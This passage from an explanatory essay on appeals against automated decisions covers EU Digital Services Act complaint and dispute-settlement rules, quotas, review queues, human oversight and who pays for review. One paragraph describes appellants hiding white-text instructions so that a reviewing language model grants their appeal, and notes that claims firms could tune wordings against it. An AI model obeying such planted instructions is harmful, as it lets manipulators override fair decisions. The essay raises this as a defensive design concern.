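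The playoffs fit the rule less well. Teams challenged more often than in the regular season, as expected with more at stake, but batters also won a larger share of their challenges, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Higher stakes alone should have led batters to try weaker challenges. They may have become better at judging pitches over the season.

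In both sports a machine reviews a human's decision, whereas an appeal against software takes a human's time. Athletes also see the ball, learn at once whether they were right and get plenty of practice. A marketplace seller with hundreds of removed listings and a hospital that regularly disputes refused claims are in a somewhat similar position. But a woman whose benefit stops may face one such decision in ten years and have little idea of her chances. If she has already used her quota on small disputes, she could be unable to appeal the loss of her benefit. An agency that sets a quota should exempt decisions with such high stakes.

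### Suspensions under the Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first and judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded complaints and their share of the total. A complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see without real analysis that it has no basis.

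Many complaints that fail aren't abusive. If a platform suspended anyone after three failed complaints, a shop that filed ten, each with a 70% chance of winning, would have a 62% chance of being suspended, while a spammer who filed two hopeless complaints would be safe. The platform therefore needs to consider the quality of the complaints as well as the number that fail.

The European Commission explains that platforms must publish how many suspensions they impose for misuse. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of these figures on a personal website, counts 1,654,304 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 of them, or 92%. Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports of illegal content.

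YouTube's figure is hard to interpret. It received about 7 million complaints in the same period and reversed 9.6% of the decisions challenged, so about 6.3 million complaints failed. Even if everyone whose complaint failed was later suspended, that is only roughly four failed complaints per suspension. YouTube may suspend people after very few complaints, or suspend the same people several times. The total may also exclude complaints it refused to process. YouTube uses the power heavily, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right or whether it uses the power fairly.

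Because a platform judges complaints about its own decisions, it can wrongly reject valid ones and then suspend its handling of complaints from people who keep sending them. An outside auditor could check for this by rereading the complaints that led to a random sample of these suspensions.

### Abusive requests and vexatious litigants

Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, people can normally make free requests for their data or for human review of an automated decision under Article 22. If a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because it repeats earlier ones, the organisation may charge a reasonable fee or refuse, but it must prove that the request meets that test.

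*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the EU, holds that even a first request for personal data can be excessive. A man in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for his data 13 days later. The company refused, citing reports that he did this systematically to claim compensation, and he demanded at least €1,000. The court held that a company may refuse if it proves that someone made the request only to create a compensation claim. Public evidence of many similar requests and claims can help to prove this. A local German court still has to decide whether that was his purpose.

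An ordinary quota wouldn't have stopped a man who sent one request to each of many companies. But a test based on the requester's purpose can also catch legitimate requests. The draft Digital Omnibus, as quoted in a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, would let organisations charge a fee or refuse when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". On the commentary's interpretation, the request would still have to be manifestly unfounded or excessive.

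A man who is refused a loan may want his data mainly to appeal. The lender could argue that appealing is not a data protection purpose, and he would then struggle to get the evidence he needs. Turki (2026) points out in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

Courts have rules for people who sue repeatedly. In California, a judge can declare someone a vexatious litigant if he has lost at least five lawsuits in seven years without a lawyer, not counting small claims. The judge can then require him to get permission before filing another lawsuit. The court has to look briefly at each new case, but he can still bring a good one.

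Under the "three strikes" rule in American federal law, once courts have dismissed three of a prisoner's cases as frivolous, malicious or legally baseless, he must pay the full filing fee in advance unless he is in imminent danger of serious physical injury. A benefits agency could make a similar exception for someone about to lose her home. British freedom-of-information law is gentler, since a public body can refuse a vexatious request but can't ban the person who sent it.

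### A quota needs a reliable identity

If a platform treats every new email address as a new person, a spammer with 50 addresses gets 50 appeal quotas. A benefits agency has an easier task because it already knows whom each decision concerns. It can print a reference number in the decision letter and accept one appeal per number. A limit of one appeal per decision is less useful to a platform when one spammer owns hundreds of accounts and can appeal the suspension of each.

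The platform could ask for an identity document. In the earlier example, it received 20,000 appeals, half of them from users it had wrongly suspended. Suppose spammers with several accounts filed 5,000 of the other appeals, and an identity check stops them all. At $10 per review, that saves $50,000. If 3% of the wrongly suspended users have no valid document, 300 people lose accounts worth $40 each, a loss of $12,000. The check looks worthwhile in this case, but if the accounts were worth $200 each, the $60,000 loss would exceed the saving.

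This calculation leaves out people who have a document but are afraid to send it, and they have some reason to be. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that someone had broken into the systems of 5CA, a company that handled some of its customer support. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government ID exposed. 5CA had used the photos to review appeals in which users had to prove they were old enough.

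The hackers wanted a ransom from Discord. SecurityWeek reported that they claimed to have more than two million ID photos. Fortune (2026) mentioned the leak when Discord's plans for new age checks caused a backlash a few months later.

An organisation can reduce this risk by deleting each photo as soon as a reviewer has checked it and recording only that the person passed. Better still, an outside identity service could confirm that a user is a real person who hasn't used up her quota, without giving the platform her document. The service would need to protect its own records.

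Limits per phone number or internet address avoid the need to collect documents, but they can block people who share a connection, as critics of the proposed limits on credit complaints warned. For example, if a charity adviser files appeals for 200 clients a year from one office, an annual limit of five per address would block 195 of them.

The organisation should count each appeal towards the quota of the person the decision affects, and let people who regularly file appeals for others register as helpers. It could still suspend a claims firm that invents cases, as long as the firm's customers can appeal for themselves.

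### Limits on length

A quota on the number of appeals doesn't limit their length, and it may encourage people to put everything they can think of into one letter. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each page, someone with a quota of two can still take up 160 minutes by sending two 40-page letters, while ten one-page appeals would take 20 minutes.

Courts have long used page limits. In US federal appeals courts, a main brief can be no longer than 30 pages or 13,000 words unless the judges allow more. An agency could set a much lower limit, such as two pages for the explanation, and not count payslips and other evidence. If all 1,250 people who appeal to the insurer in the earlier example sent 40-page letters, reviewers would need 1,667 hours just to read them, compared with 83 hours under a two-page limit.

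A two-page limit on appeals puts chatbot users at little disadvantage, because a chatbot can shorten a letter as easily as lengthen it. Someone who writes without help may find it hard to fit a complicated history into two pages, so reviewers should be able to ask for more. A page limit also needs a quota, because otherwise people can split a 40-page letter into 20 short appeals.

A form with separate boxes for the decision, the disputed fact and the evidence can save more time than a page limit. Software can also group the answers to show when hundreds of people are disputing the same calculation.

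But the form also needs a small box for anything else. If it had asked the woman in the Robodebt example only which income figure was wrong, she would have had nowhere to write that she had earned nothing after December.

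## Which appeals should a human read first, and can a machine decide the rest?

Quotas and page limits make the pile of appeals smaller, but reviewers still have to choose which one to read next. A good rule is to give each appeal a score and start with the highest:

score = chance that the decision was wrong × harm per day of waiting if it was / minutes of review

Suppose three people appeal to a platform on the same morning:

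| Appeal | Chance of a mistake | Harm per day | Review time | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspended personal account | 60% | $10 | 30 minutes | 0.2 |
| Suspended online shop | 10% | $300 | 60 minutes | 0.5 |
| Deleted post | 30% | $5 | 2 minutes | 0.75 |

The deleted post comes first because it holds up the other two by only two minutes. The personal account comes last, even though the platform is most likely to have got that one wrong.

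The minutes each review takes matter because the other appeal has to wait that long. If the reviewer reads the shop's appeal first, the post waits an extra hour, at an expected cost of 19 cents. If she reads the post first, the shop waits an extra two minutes, which costs 13 cents. Both figures count eight working hours as a day.

The differences add up in a long queue. Suppose 100 appeals of each kind are waiting, and one reviewer needs 19 working days to get through them:

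| Order | Expected harm from waiting | Average wait for a shop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest score first | $29,900 | 6.7 days |
| First come, first served | $36,100 | 9.6 days |
| Likeliest mistakes first | $41,800 | 13.0 days |

First come, first served does worse because when an appeal arrives has nothing to do with the harm or how long the review takes. Starting with the cases most likely to be mistakes does even worse in this example, because the reviewer spends her first six days on personal accounts while each wrongly suspended shop loses $300 a day.

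A woman whose $400 monthly benefit has stopped loses about $13 a day, so a harm figure that counted only dollars would put her far behind the shop, even though she may have nothing else to live on. The organisation should take the figure from its own records where it can, because anyone can use a chatbot to add a false claim of eviction to a letter. It can first estimate the chance of a mistake from past results in similar cases, then update the estimate after a quick look at the appeal, like Shavell's preliminary review.

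### When the harm changes over time

Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost of delay per unit of time and μ is the number of reviews a worker can finish in that time. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues note in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) that the rule is optimal if the cost of delaying each case grows at a steady rate. For many appeals, the cost grows unevenly. Restoring a deleted post about Saturday's demonstration does little good on Sunday, while a stopped benefit may do most of its harm when the rent falls due.

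Their paper, which two Meta employees co-wrote, gives an example from ordinary moderation. A text and a video arrive in each period, and a reviewer has time for only one of them. Leaving the text up costs 2 per period for five periods. The video costs 3 in the first period, and then it is equally likely to stop attracting viewers and cost nothing or to go viral and cost 6 in each of the next four. The cμ rule puts the video first because 3 is more than 2, and so does a rule based on total expected cost, by 15 to 10. But a reviewer who takes the text first will know one period later whether the video has gone viral, and half the time she won't need to review it.

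Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a scoring method and simulated it using the viewing histories of real YouTube videos and made-up probabilities that each video broke the rules. Compared with existing methods, it cut views of violating posts by at least 3.6%, or achieved the same result with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The gain could be smaller for appeals, because a platform can measure the audience of a post that is still up but can only guess how many people would have seen a post it has removed.

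### How organisations order cases in practice

According to Gocmen and colleagues, platforms use three ways to rank posts for human review. Some start with the posts most likely to break the rules. Others multiply that probability by a post's recent views or by its expected future views. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists severity, virality and likelihood of a violation as its criteria. None of these methods, as described, accounts for review time, so a long video could hold up dozens of short comments.

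Platforms also split cases into queues before ranking them. *QUEST* (2021), a paper about Facebook's system, describes separate queues for different kinds of job, such as hate speech in one national market. This sends cases to reviewers who know the language, but a weak case in a well-staffed queue may get an answer before a strong one in a language with few reviewers.

Sometimes the law sets the order. The Digital Services Act gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that a national regulator has approved. In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 8.4 hours to act on their reports and 9.2 hours to act on everyone else's, so the priority made little difference to the typical wait.

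The US Social Security Administration generally schedules disability hearings in the order people requested them, but it moves some to the front, including those of people who are terminally ill or can't get food, medicine or shelter. This method is much cruder than a score, but it is easy to explain to the people waiting and doesn't require estimating who will win.

A score's accuracy depends on the predictions in it. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adjusts the cμ rule for a classifier's mistakes and tests the result on the moderation of text comments. To see why the rule needs adjusting, suppose delay costs $30 a day for an urgent appeal and $2 for any other, and only 30% of the appeals that the software labels urgent actually are. Delaying an appeal with that label then costs $10.40 a day on average, and the organisation should use that figure instead of $30.

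### Why someone must read the low-ranked appeals

If the organisation followed the score alone, it might never read some appeals. Appeals about new posts and shops could fill the reviewer's day, and the personal account with a 60% chance of a mistake would stay at the bottom of the queue. Its owner has the same right to an answer as anyone else. The organisation should therefore set a maximum wait, after which an appeal goes to the front whatever its score.

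The reviewer should also read some low-ranked appeals at random, to check the ranking. Suppose the software gives appeals written in Polish a 2% chance of success when the true figure is 30%. They sink to the bottom of the queue, so nobody reads them and the error goes uncorrected. If the reviewer picked 50 of them at random, she would expect 15 to succeed, rather than the one the software predicted. A random audit of decisions that nobody appealed would not reveal this fault.

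In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) build this kind of check into a mathematical model of moderation. "Learning to defer" means training software to recognise which cases it should pass to a person. Most earlier researchers assigned a fixed penalty to each human review and assumed the answer came back at once. Lykouris and Weng add a queue, so each case the software passes on delays the others.

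They criticise the usual practice, in which software decides the clear cases and sends a person everything between two fixed thresholds. One problem is that a borderline average doesn't always make a human review valuable. Take two invented kinds of image:

| | Borderline images | Images that look like nudity |
|---|---|---|
| What they contain | Half do 1 unit of harm, half do 1 unit of good | 90% do 5 units of harm, 10% are medical and do 20 units of good |
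| Average | 0 | 2.5 units of harm |
| Software's best decision | Either | Remove them all |
| Average loss from that decision | 0.5 | 2 |

The software assigns higher confidence to the second kind, but a human review of that kind prevents four times as much harm because the few mistakes are serious. The breast-cancer photograph from the earlier examples would be one such mistake.

Fixed thresholds also don't account for how busy reviewers are. In Lykouris and Weng's method, the software sends a case to a person only if the loss that a review would avoid is greater than the estimated loss from the extra delay, which rises with the number of similar cases waiting. If each waiting case adds 0.05 to the loss from delay, the software would send both kinds of image when five similar cases are waiting, only the second kind when 20 are waiting, and neither when 50 are.

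Lykouris and Weng measure each method against a benchmark that has the same number of reviewers. If people keep viewing posts for four times as long, the shortfall from using only software or only humans can quadruple, while the shortfall from their method at most roughly doubles. To learn how to handle kinds of posts it is still uncertain about, the software also sends some of them to a person, even when the single post wouldn't justify a review. These posts go to the front of the queue, but only one may wait at a time, so they can't take up all the reviewers' time.

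The model assumes that humans always find the right answer, which is optimistic. It also assumes that the platform may refuse a human review. An organisation whose users have a right to human review can use the same reasoning to decide how much time each case gets, but it can't refuse to review a case because the queue is long.

### One ruling for many appeals

Reviewers can save more time by grouping appeals than by ordering them better. Suppose 500 people appeal because an agency averaged their income, as in Robodebt. Each person has a 30% chance of winning, loses $10 a day and needs an hour of review, so each appeal scores 0.05 and would rank below all three appeals in the earlier example.

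Reviewers spend most of that hour on the same question, whether averaging can support a debt at all. If a senior reviewer spends ten hours answering it, and colleagues then spend two minutes applying the answer to each case, the group takes 27 hours instead of 500. The group's score is 0.94, which puts it first.

Grouping also prevents contradictory answers. In 2023 Meta's software flagged a video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times for possible incitement. One human reviewer found that it broke the rules and another that it didn't, before specialists decided to leave it up. If many people had appealed about copies of that video, the result could have depended on which reviewer handled each appeal. To avoid such contradictions, Meta applies the original human decision to duplicates when several people report the same content as illegal.

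If one ruling decides 500 appeals, a mistake in it affects all of them. The reviewer should therefore read several appeals from the group before deciding, preferably including the best-argued one, and anyone whose facts differ should be able to leave the group. The woman in the Robodebt example shares the question about averaging with everyone else, but only her payslips show what she earned.

Software can find the groups, but it should sort appeals by the rule, data source and program version behind each decision, not by the wording of the letters. Two people who use the same chatbot may send nearly identical letters about unrelated problems, and people with the same problem may describe it differently.

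### What the Digital Services Act forbids

Under Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not take those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to look at every complaint.

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that the law doesn't require a human to review every complaint. Supervision can mean overseeing a system, and a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint systems, not to single complaints. But Article 20(6) itself refers to decisions, and if software rejects a complaint that nobody sees, it is hard to explain what the decision was based on besides the software.

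Griffin and Stallman also think that universal human review would be bad policy, because overworked and badly paid moderators would glance at each case and approve what the software had done. They would prefer a smaller, better-trained staff who study representative samples and fix the faults they find. But they think people who lose a whole account should generally be able to communicate with a person.

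Griffin and Stallman's proposal would probably find more faults in the software, but it offers little to someone whose complaint isn't in the sample. Reviewing every appeal is also more practical than they suggest. At five minutes each, the 165 million decisions that EU users contested in two years would take 13.75 million hours to review, which is the work of about 4,300 full-time reviewers across all the platforms. Gocmen and colleagues report that platforms such as Meta and TikTok already employ tens of thousands. The total would be higher if reviews took 20 minutes or demand was uneven across languages. Even so, Griffin and Stallman have a stronger case about the quality of the reviews than about the number of people needed.

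Outside auditors have found almost nothing wrong with how platforms apply Article 20(6). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 very large platforms and search engines. On this duty, 90% of the audit opinions were positive and the other 10% were positive with comments. By contrast, 24% of opinions on the duty to tell people the outcome promptly were negative.

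The audit of X shows how little a positive opinion can involve. In the report that X (2025) published, the auditor, BDO, says it asked X about its process and inspected material from the complaint system. BDO concluded that a qualified member of staff had taken each decision, so it apparently checked that a person had decided every case it inspected. Griffin and Stallman think the law demands less than that. The public version of the report conceals what BDO inspected and does not indicate how long the staff spent on a complaint or how often they disagreed with the software.

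There are other reasons to be cautious about these audits. X changed auditors after a critical first audit. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X was the only company in that first round to receive negative opinions on its handling of systemic risks. The Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for declining to assess duties that the European Commission was already investigating.

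HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found that processing times at TikTok and X were highly uniform, and argues that this points to automated decisions without the label the law requires. The uniformity is some evidence of automation, but a platform could produce the same pattern by sending out human decisions in batches. The finding also concerns moderation in general, not just complaints.

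### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of winning and of having someone understand their situation.

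These choices were hypothetical, and an organisation with a long queue can't give everyone a quick answer from a person. Someone who relies on her account for income might well prefer a machine's answer today to a person's answer next month, especially if she could still appeal to a person afterwards.

A human reviewer doesn't guarantee that users can participate in an appeal either. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, users did not appear to be able to add an explanation or evidence to an appeal. Meta disputed the finding. If the Commission is right, a user with a breast-cancer photograph could get a human reviewer and still have no way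 to explain what the photograph was for.

### Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

People who check software's decisions may accept them too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Griffin and Stallman expect heavy workloads to make it worse, but they cite research on other automated systems and didn't test moderators. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a report on flawed assumptions about human oversight and safeguards that could make it work, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

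The Michigan fraud cases are a warning from practice, since many of the investigators accepted the software's averaging.

But people don't always defer. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where the software sometimes showed staff a wrongly calculated risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike a Michigan investigator who looked only at quarterly wages, they had something to compare the score with, because they also knew what the caller had told them.

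The 30% overturn rate on EU platforms also means that reviewers don't always defer to the automated decision, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. If half of the contested decisions were wrong, reviewers who caught 60% of the mistakes and made none of their own would overturn 30% of the decisions.

An organisation can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by planting appeals with known answers in the queue. If reviewers correct only 60 of 100 planted mistakes, they miss about 40% of mistakes of that kind. The organisation can then test whether they do better with more time, or when they reach their own view before seeing the software's decision.

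### A second model with a person behind it

A different model from the one that made the decision could review appeals. It would see the appellant's evidence but not the original result, so it would be less likely to repeat that result. It could read a 40-page letter in seconds, and might judge it better than a moderator who has two minutes. The safest design would let the model grant appeals but send every appeal it would reject to a person.

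Take 1,000 appeals, of which 300 are good, and 20 minutes for each human review. Suppose a truly independent model recognises 80% of the good appeals, but a model with the same blind spots as the first recognises only 30%. Either one also grants 5% of the bad appeals by mistake:

| | Independent model | Model with shared blind spots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good appeals granted at once | 240 | 90 |
| Bad appeals granted at once | 35 | 35 |
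| Appeals left for a person | 725 | 875 |
| Hours of human review | 242 | 292 |
| Good appeals lost if no person reads the rest | 60 | 210 |

Without a second model, the reviewers would need 333 hours. Even the poor model saves them some time, and 90 people get their accounts back the same day. The model's quality matters far more if the organisation also lets it reject appeals, because then 210 people with good cases lose. Two models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, because they learned from similar data or follow the same badly written rule. The organisation should test them together on cases with known answers and count how often both are wrong.

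People will also tailor their appeals to the model. An appellant could hide an instruction to grant the appeal in white text on a white page. A claims firm could try hundreds of wordings and reuse whichever succeeds most often. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, rewording a complaint changed the sums that language models awarded, so honest people would be affected too. An organisation can reduce the risk by having one program copy the dates and amounts into fixed fields, then giving the deciding model only those fields and the organisation's own records. But a case that depends on an unusual explanation won't fit into the fields, so it should go to a person.

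Automatic grants can hurt someone too. If a person complains that the platform left up a post they reported, granting the complaint takes down someone else's post. Article 20(6) also makes no exception for decisions in the complainant's favour. On Griffin and Stallman's reading, it might be enough for staff to supervise the model and check samples, but on the stricter reading an employee would have to approve each grant.

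The objection about losing a hearing remains even if the model is more accurate than the reviewers. A model instructed to average incomes would still confirm the Robodebt claimant's debt, so she needs to reach a person who can set that rule aside.

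## Who should pay for the review?

There is a good case for charging the cost of appeals to the organisation that made the decision. It chose the software and the threshold at which the software removes a post or refuses a claim. It can also reduce mistakes, for instance by having staff check doubtful cases first, and paying for appeals gives it a financial reason to do so.

How much it saves depends on which appeals it pays for. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a year, 50,000 of them wrongly. Users take 500 of the wrong removals and 950 of the correct ones to an outside body, which always reaches the right answer and spends €95 on each case, or €137,750 in total. The platform could cover this by paying €95 for every appeal, or €275.50 for each of the 500 appeals it loses:

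| What the platform does | Saving if it pays for every appeal | Saving if it pays only when it loses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halves its mistakes | €21,375 | €68,875 |
| Hides the appeal link from nine in ten users | €123,975 | €123,975 |

Charging the platform only for appeals it loses gives it more than three times as much incentive to improve its decisions as charging it for every appeal. But the outside body would then earn money only when it ruled against the platform. A fee for every appeal removes this incentive to rule against the platform, though the body still earns more when more people appeal. Under either rule, the platform saves the most money by making the appeal link hard to find.

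The fee can also be larger than the sum in dispute. A British financial company that pays £650 for an ombudsman case has a reason to settle a £300 complaint whatever its merits. A claims firm can therefore file weak complaints and wait for offers.

### How Article 21 divides the cost

The EU chose to charge the platforms. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision about a post or account to an independent dispute settlement body, and so can people who reported a post that the platform left up. They choose the body and don't have to complain to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex.

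A national regulator must certify each body, for up to five years at a time. By September 2026 there were eleven, all free to users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The law also allows them to charge users what Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), calls a small nominal fee.

If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, it can't recover its costs from the user unless the body finds that the user "manifestly" acted in bad faith. That standard is high, and a user who merely has a weak case doesn't meet it. Germany's general conciliation body for consumer disputes, the Universalschlichtungsstelle, has a similar arrangement. Traders pay, and consumers can be charged €30 only if their application is abusive.

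The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body's ruling isn't binding, so a user who wins may still have to go to court to get an account back.

Fees must be reasonable and no higher than the body's costs. They vary widely, as two published schedules show. ADR Center's *Service Fees* lists the charges of an Italian body, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* gives those with which an Irish body began work in 2024:

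| Case | Fee to the platform |
|---|---:|
| ADR Center: inadmissible complaint | €0 |
| ADR Center: platform reverses its decision, or the parties settle, before the ruling | €250 |
| ADR Center: ruling that takes up to two hours | €500 |
| ADR Center: ruling on a complex case | up to €1,500 |
| Appeals Centre Europe: any ruling, at launch | €95 |

Appeals Centre Europe also planned to charge users a €5 deposit, which it would refund if they won and credit to the platform if they lost. Filing is now free.

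Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator that certified the Centre, explains in its *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) how it checked for bad incentives. It found that the fees did not exceed estimated costs, and that employees' pay did not depend on how many cases they decided or who won. It also examined the Centre's start-up money, a grant from a trust that Meta had set up and no longer controls, and was satisfied that the Centre was independent of Meta.

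These rules stop a reviewer from earning a bonus by ruling against TikTok. But a body funded by fees still has an interest in taking more cases, because it needs enough income to cover its salaries. Users also choose where to complain, and may favour a body that often rules for them. Sullivan and colleagues argue that a fee structure meant to improve quality has given way to "one that drives quantity", and they want empirical research on the problem. Sullivan runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which represents the platforms that pay these fees in talks with the dispute bodies.

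### Seven in ten rulings were default decisions

People and organisations sent more than 24,000 disputes to the Irish body between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. About 12,400 were eligible, and by the end of March it had ruled on some 10,300 of them, after 65 days on average:

| Ruling | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
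| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

A default decision is a ruling for the appellant made because the other side did not supply the material or answer in time. The Centre may issue one if the platform hasn't sent the disputed content within 30 days. In cases where it saw the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. Including defaults would raise the figure to 88%, but the increase would not be evidence of how well the platforms moderate. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gives a figure of more than three-quarters for the Centre's first ten months, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many defaults it includes.

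Most of the defaults came from suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible disputes were about suspensions, but the Centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions, a much lower share than for other disputes. Nobody knows whether the thousands of other suspensions were mistakes.

In credit reporting, a missed deadline gets the disputed entry deleted, but a platform can ignore a default ruling. When it does, the user gets an email saying she has won, but her account stays suspended. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users frustrated by this.

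The fees do little to stop platforms from defaulting. Suppose a platform pays €95 per ruling, and finding a post and sending it to the reviewers costs another €20 in staff time. The platform pays €115 if it cooperates and €95 if it doesn't, and it can disregard the result in both cases. Dropping the fee for defaults would make silence even cheaper, so the dispute bodies have good reason to insist on charging it. A higher fee for defaults than for reviewed cases would give platforms a financial reason to answer, if the regulator accepted the extra cost as genuine.

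The fees are also probably too small, and charged on too few cases, to persuade platforms to retrain their classifiers. Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounted for about 10,200 of the Centre's eligible disputes. At the launch fee, these would cost Meta less than €1 million in total, and its 2024 revenue was about $165 billion. The European Commission counted just over 1,800 outside disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, while users contest tens of millions of decisions a year through the platforms' internal systems.

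### TikTok complies and Meta mostly doesn't

User Rights, a body in Berlin, tracks what platforms do after it rules. The platforms pay for its work too, through fees that are capped and subject to official review, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, includes its 2025 results in a comparison of five bodies. Two of the five writers work for User Rights and the other three for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. They have an interest in showing that the system is useful, although their figures also show its weaknesses.

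User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of cases with a substantive legal review. The first figure is higher partly because missing information counts against the platform. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% of rulings rested on missing information, and nearly all of these favored the user.

Eder and colleagues give two measures of what happened next:

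| | TikTok | Meta's platforms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content ended up as User Rights recommended | almost 90% | about 13% |
| The user got what they asked for | 69% | under 7% |

The first measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. The second is the better guide for someone deciding whether to complain. LinkedIn's figure on that measure was 53%.

User Rights charges TikTok and Meta under the same law, so fees probably don't explain a gap this wide. The two companies may receive different kinds of disputes, and some platforms have trouble finding old decisions in their records. Platforms are also free to reject rulings, so each can decide how seriously to take them.

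Many users got a remedy before any ruling. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. Such reversals settled 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. At a smaller body, the Central European Appeals Hub, they settled 16 of 165 cases.

If early reversals were free, a platform could wait to see who complained, restore those accounts and pay nothing, but if they cost as much as a ruling, it would save little by giving in early. ADR Center's half-price fee is a compromise. According to the European Commission, a German conciliation body for disputes with architects and engineers goes further by cutting its fee to €50 plus tax for disputes above €200 if the trader accepts the whole claim at once.

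In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Thomas Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues that rulings matter even when they don't bind anyone, because they reveal patterns such as hate speech that platforms leave up after people report it. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of such cases. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Act lists following these rulings as one way to do so.

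There is little sign so far that the patterns have changed the platforms' decisions. Three civil society groups submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes that the Centre was able to review, all about posts that the platforms had left up. The Centre ruled against the platform in 68% of them, but knew of only a handful of cases in which the platform had then acted. If a platform won't remove the individual post, it probably hasn't fixed the system that missed it either.

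### What the platforms object to

Appeals Centre Europe received no content from YouTube in its first ten months and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube said the Centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary" for it to share users' data, as Black Belt News Network reported. The concern was reasonable in principle, since a dispute over a comment can involve other people's posts and personal details. The two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began to send content. In the year to March 2026, which began before the agreement, the Centre reviewed 227 cases about posts that YouTube had left up and overturned YouTube's decision in 53% of them. The Centre doesn't always need a platform's help with such cases, because it can open a post that is still online through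 the link the user supplies.

Other disagreements concern what counts as a dispute. The ODS Network, the bodies' trade group, lists them in *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). Some platforms say that Article 21 covers decisions about information, not suspensions for an account owner's behaviour. That argument makes sense when the owner spread malware or logged in from a blocked device. It is much weaker when the "behaviour" is a series of posts that the platform judged to break its rules, because a mistake about any one of them may have caused the suspension.

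Platforms also argue that a dispute ends when the restriction does. In one of the network's examples, a user wrote about a candidate on 25 November, six days before an election. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. It then refused to take part in the case because the restriction had expired. If regulators accepted this argument, platforms could avoid outside review by keeping their restrictions short.

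Some platforms restore an account once a dispute settlement body contacts them, then say that no dispute exists and refuse to pay for the work the body has already done. They also want to see how the bodies sort cases into price bands. The ODS Network replies that regulators should assess the fees and that platforms shouldn't contest them case by case. ADR Center's price can triple if it classes a case as complex, so platforms have a fair claim to know the criteria, which ADR Center does publish.

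Eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe rose ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026. This could mean that the bodies are generating cases at the platforms' expense, but in those months the centre also began to accept disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts. The network says its members' data show no worrying pattern of abuse, and adds that only the platform can tell when a user has taken the same dispute to several bodies.

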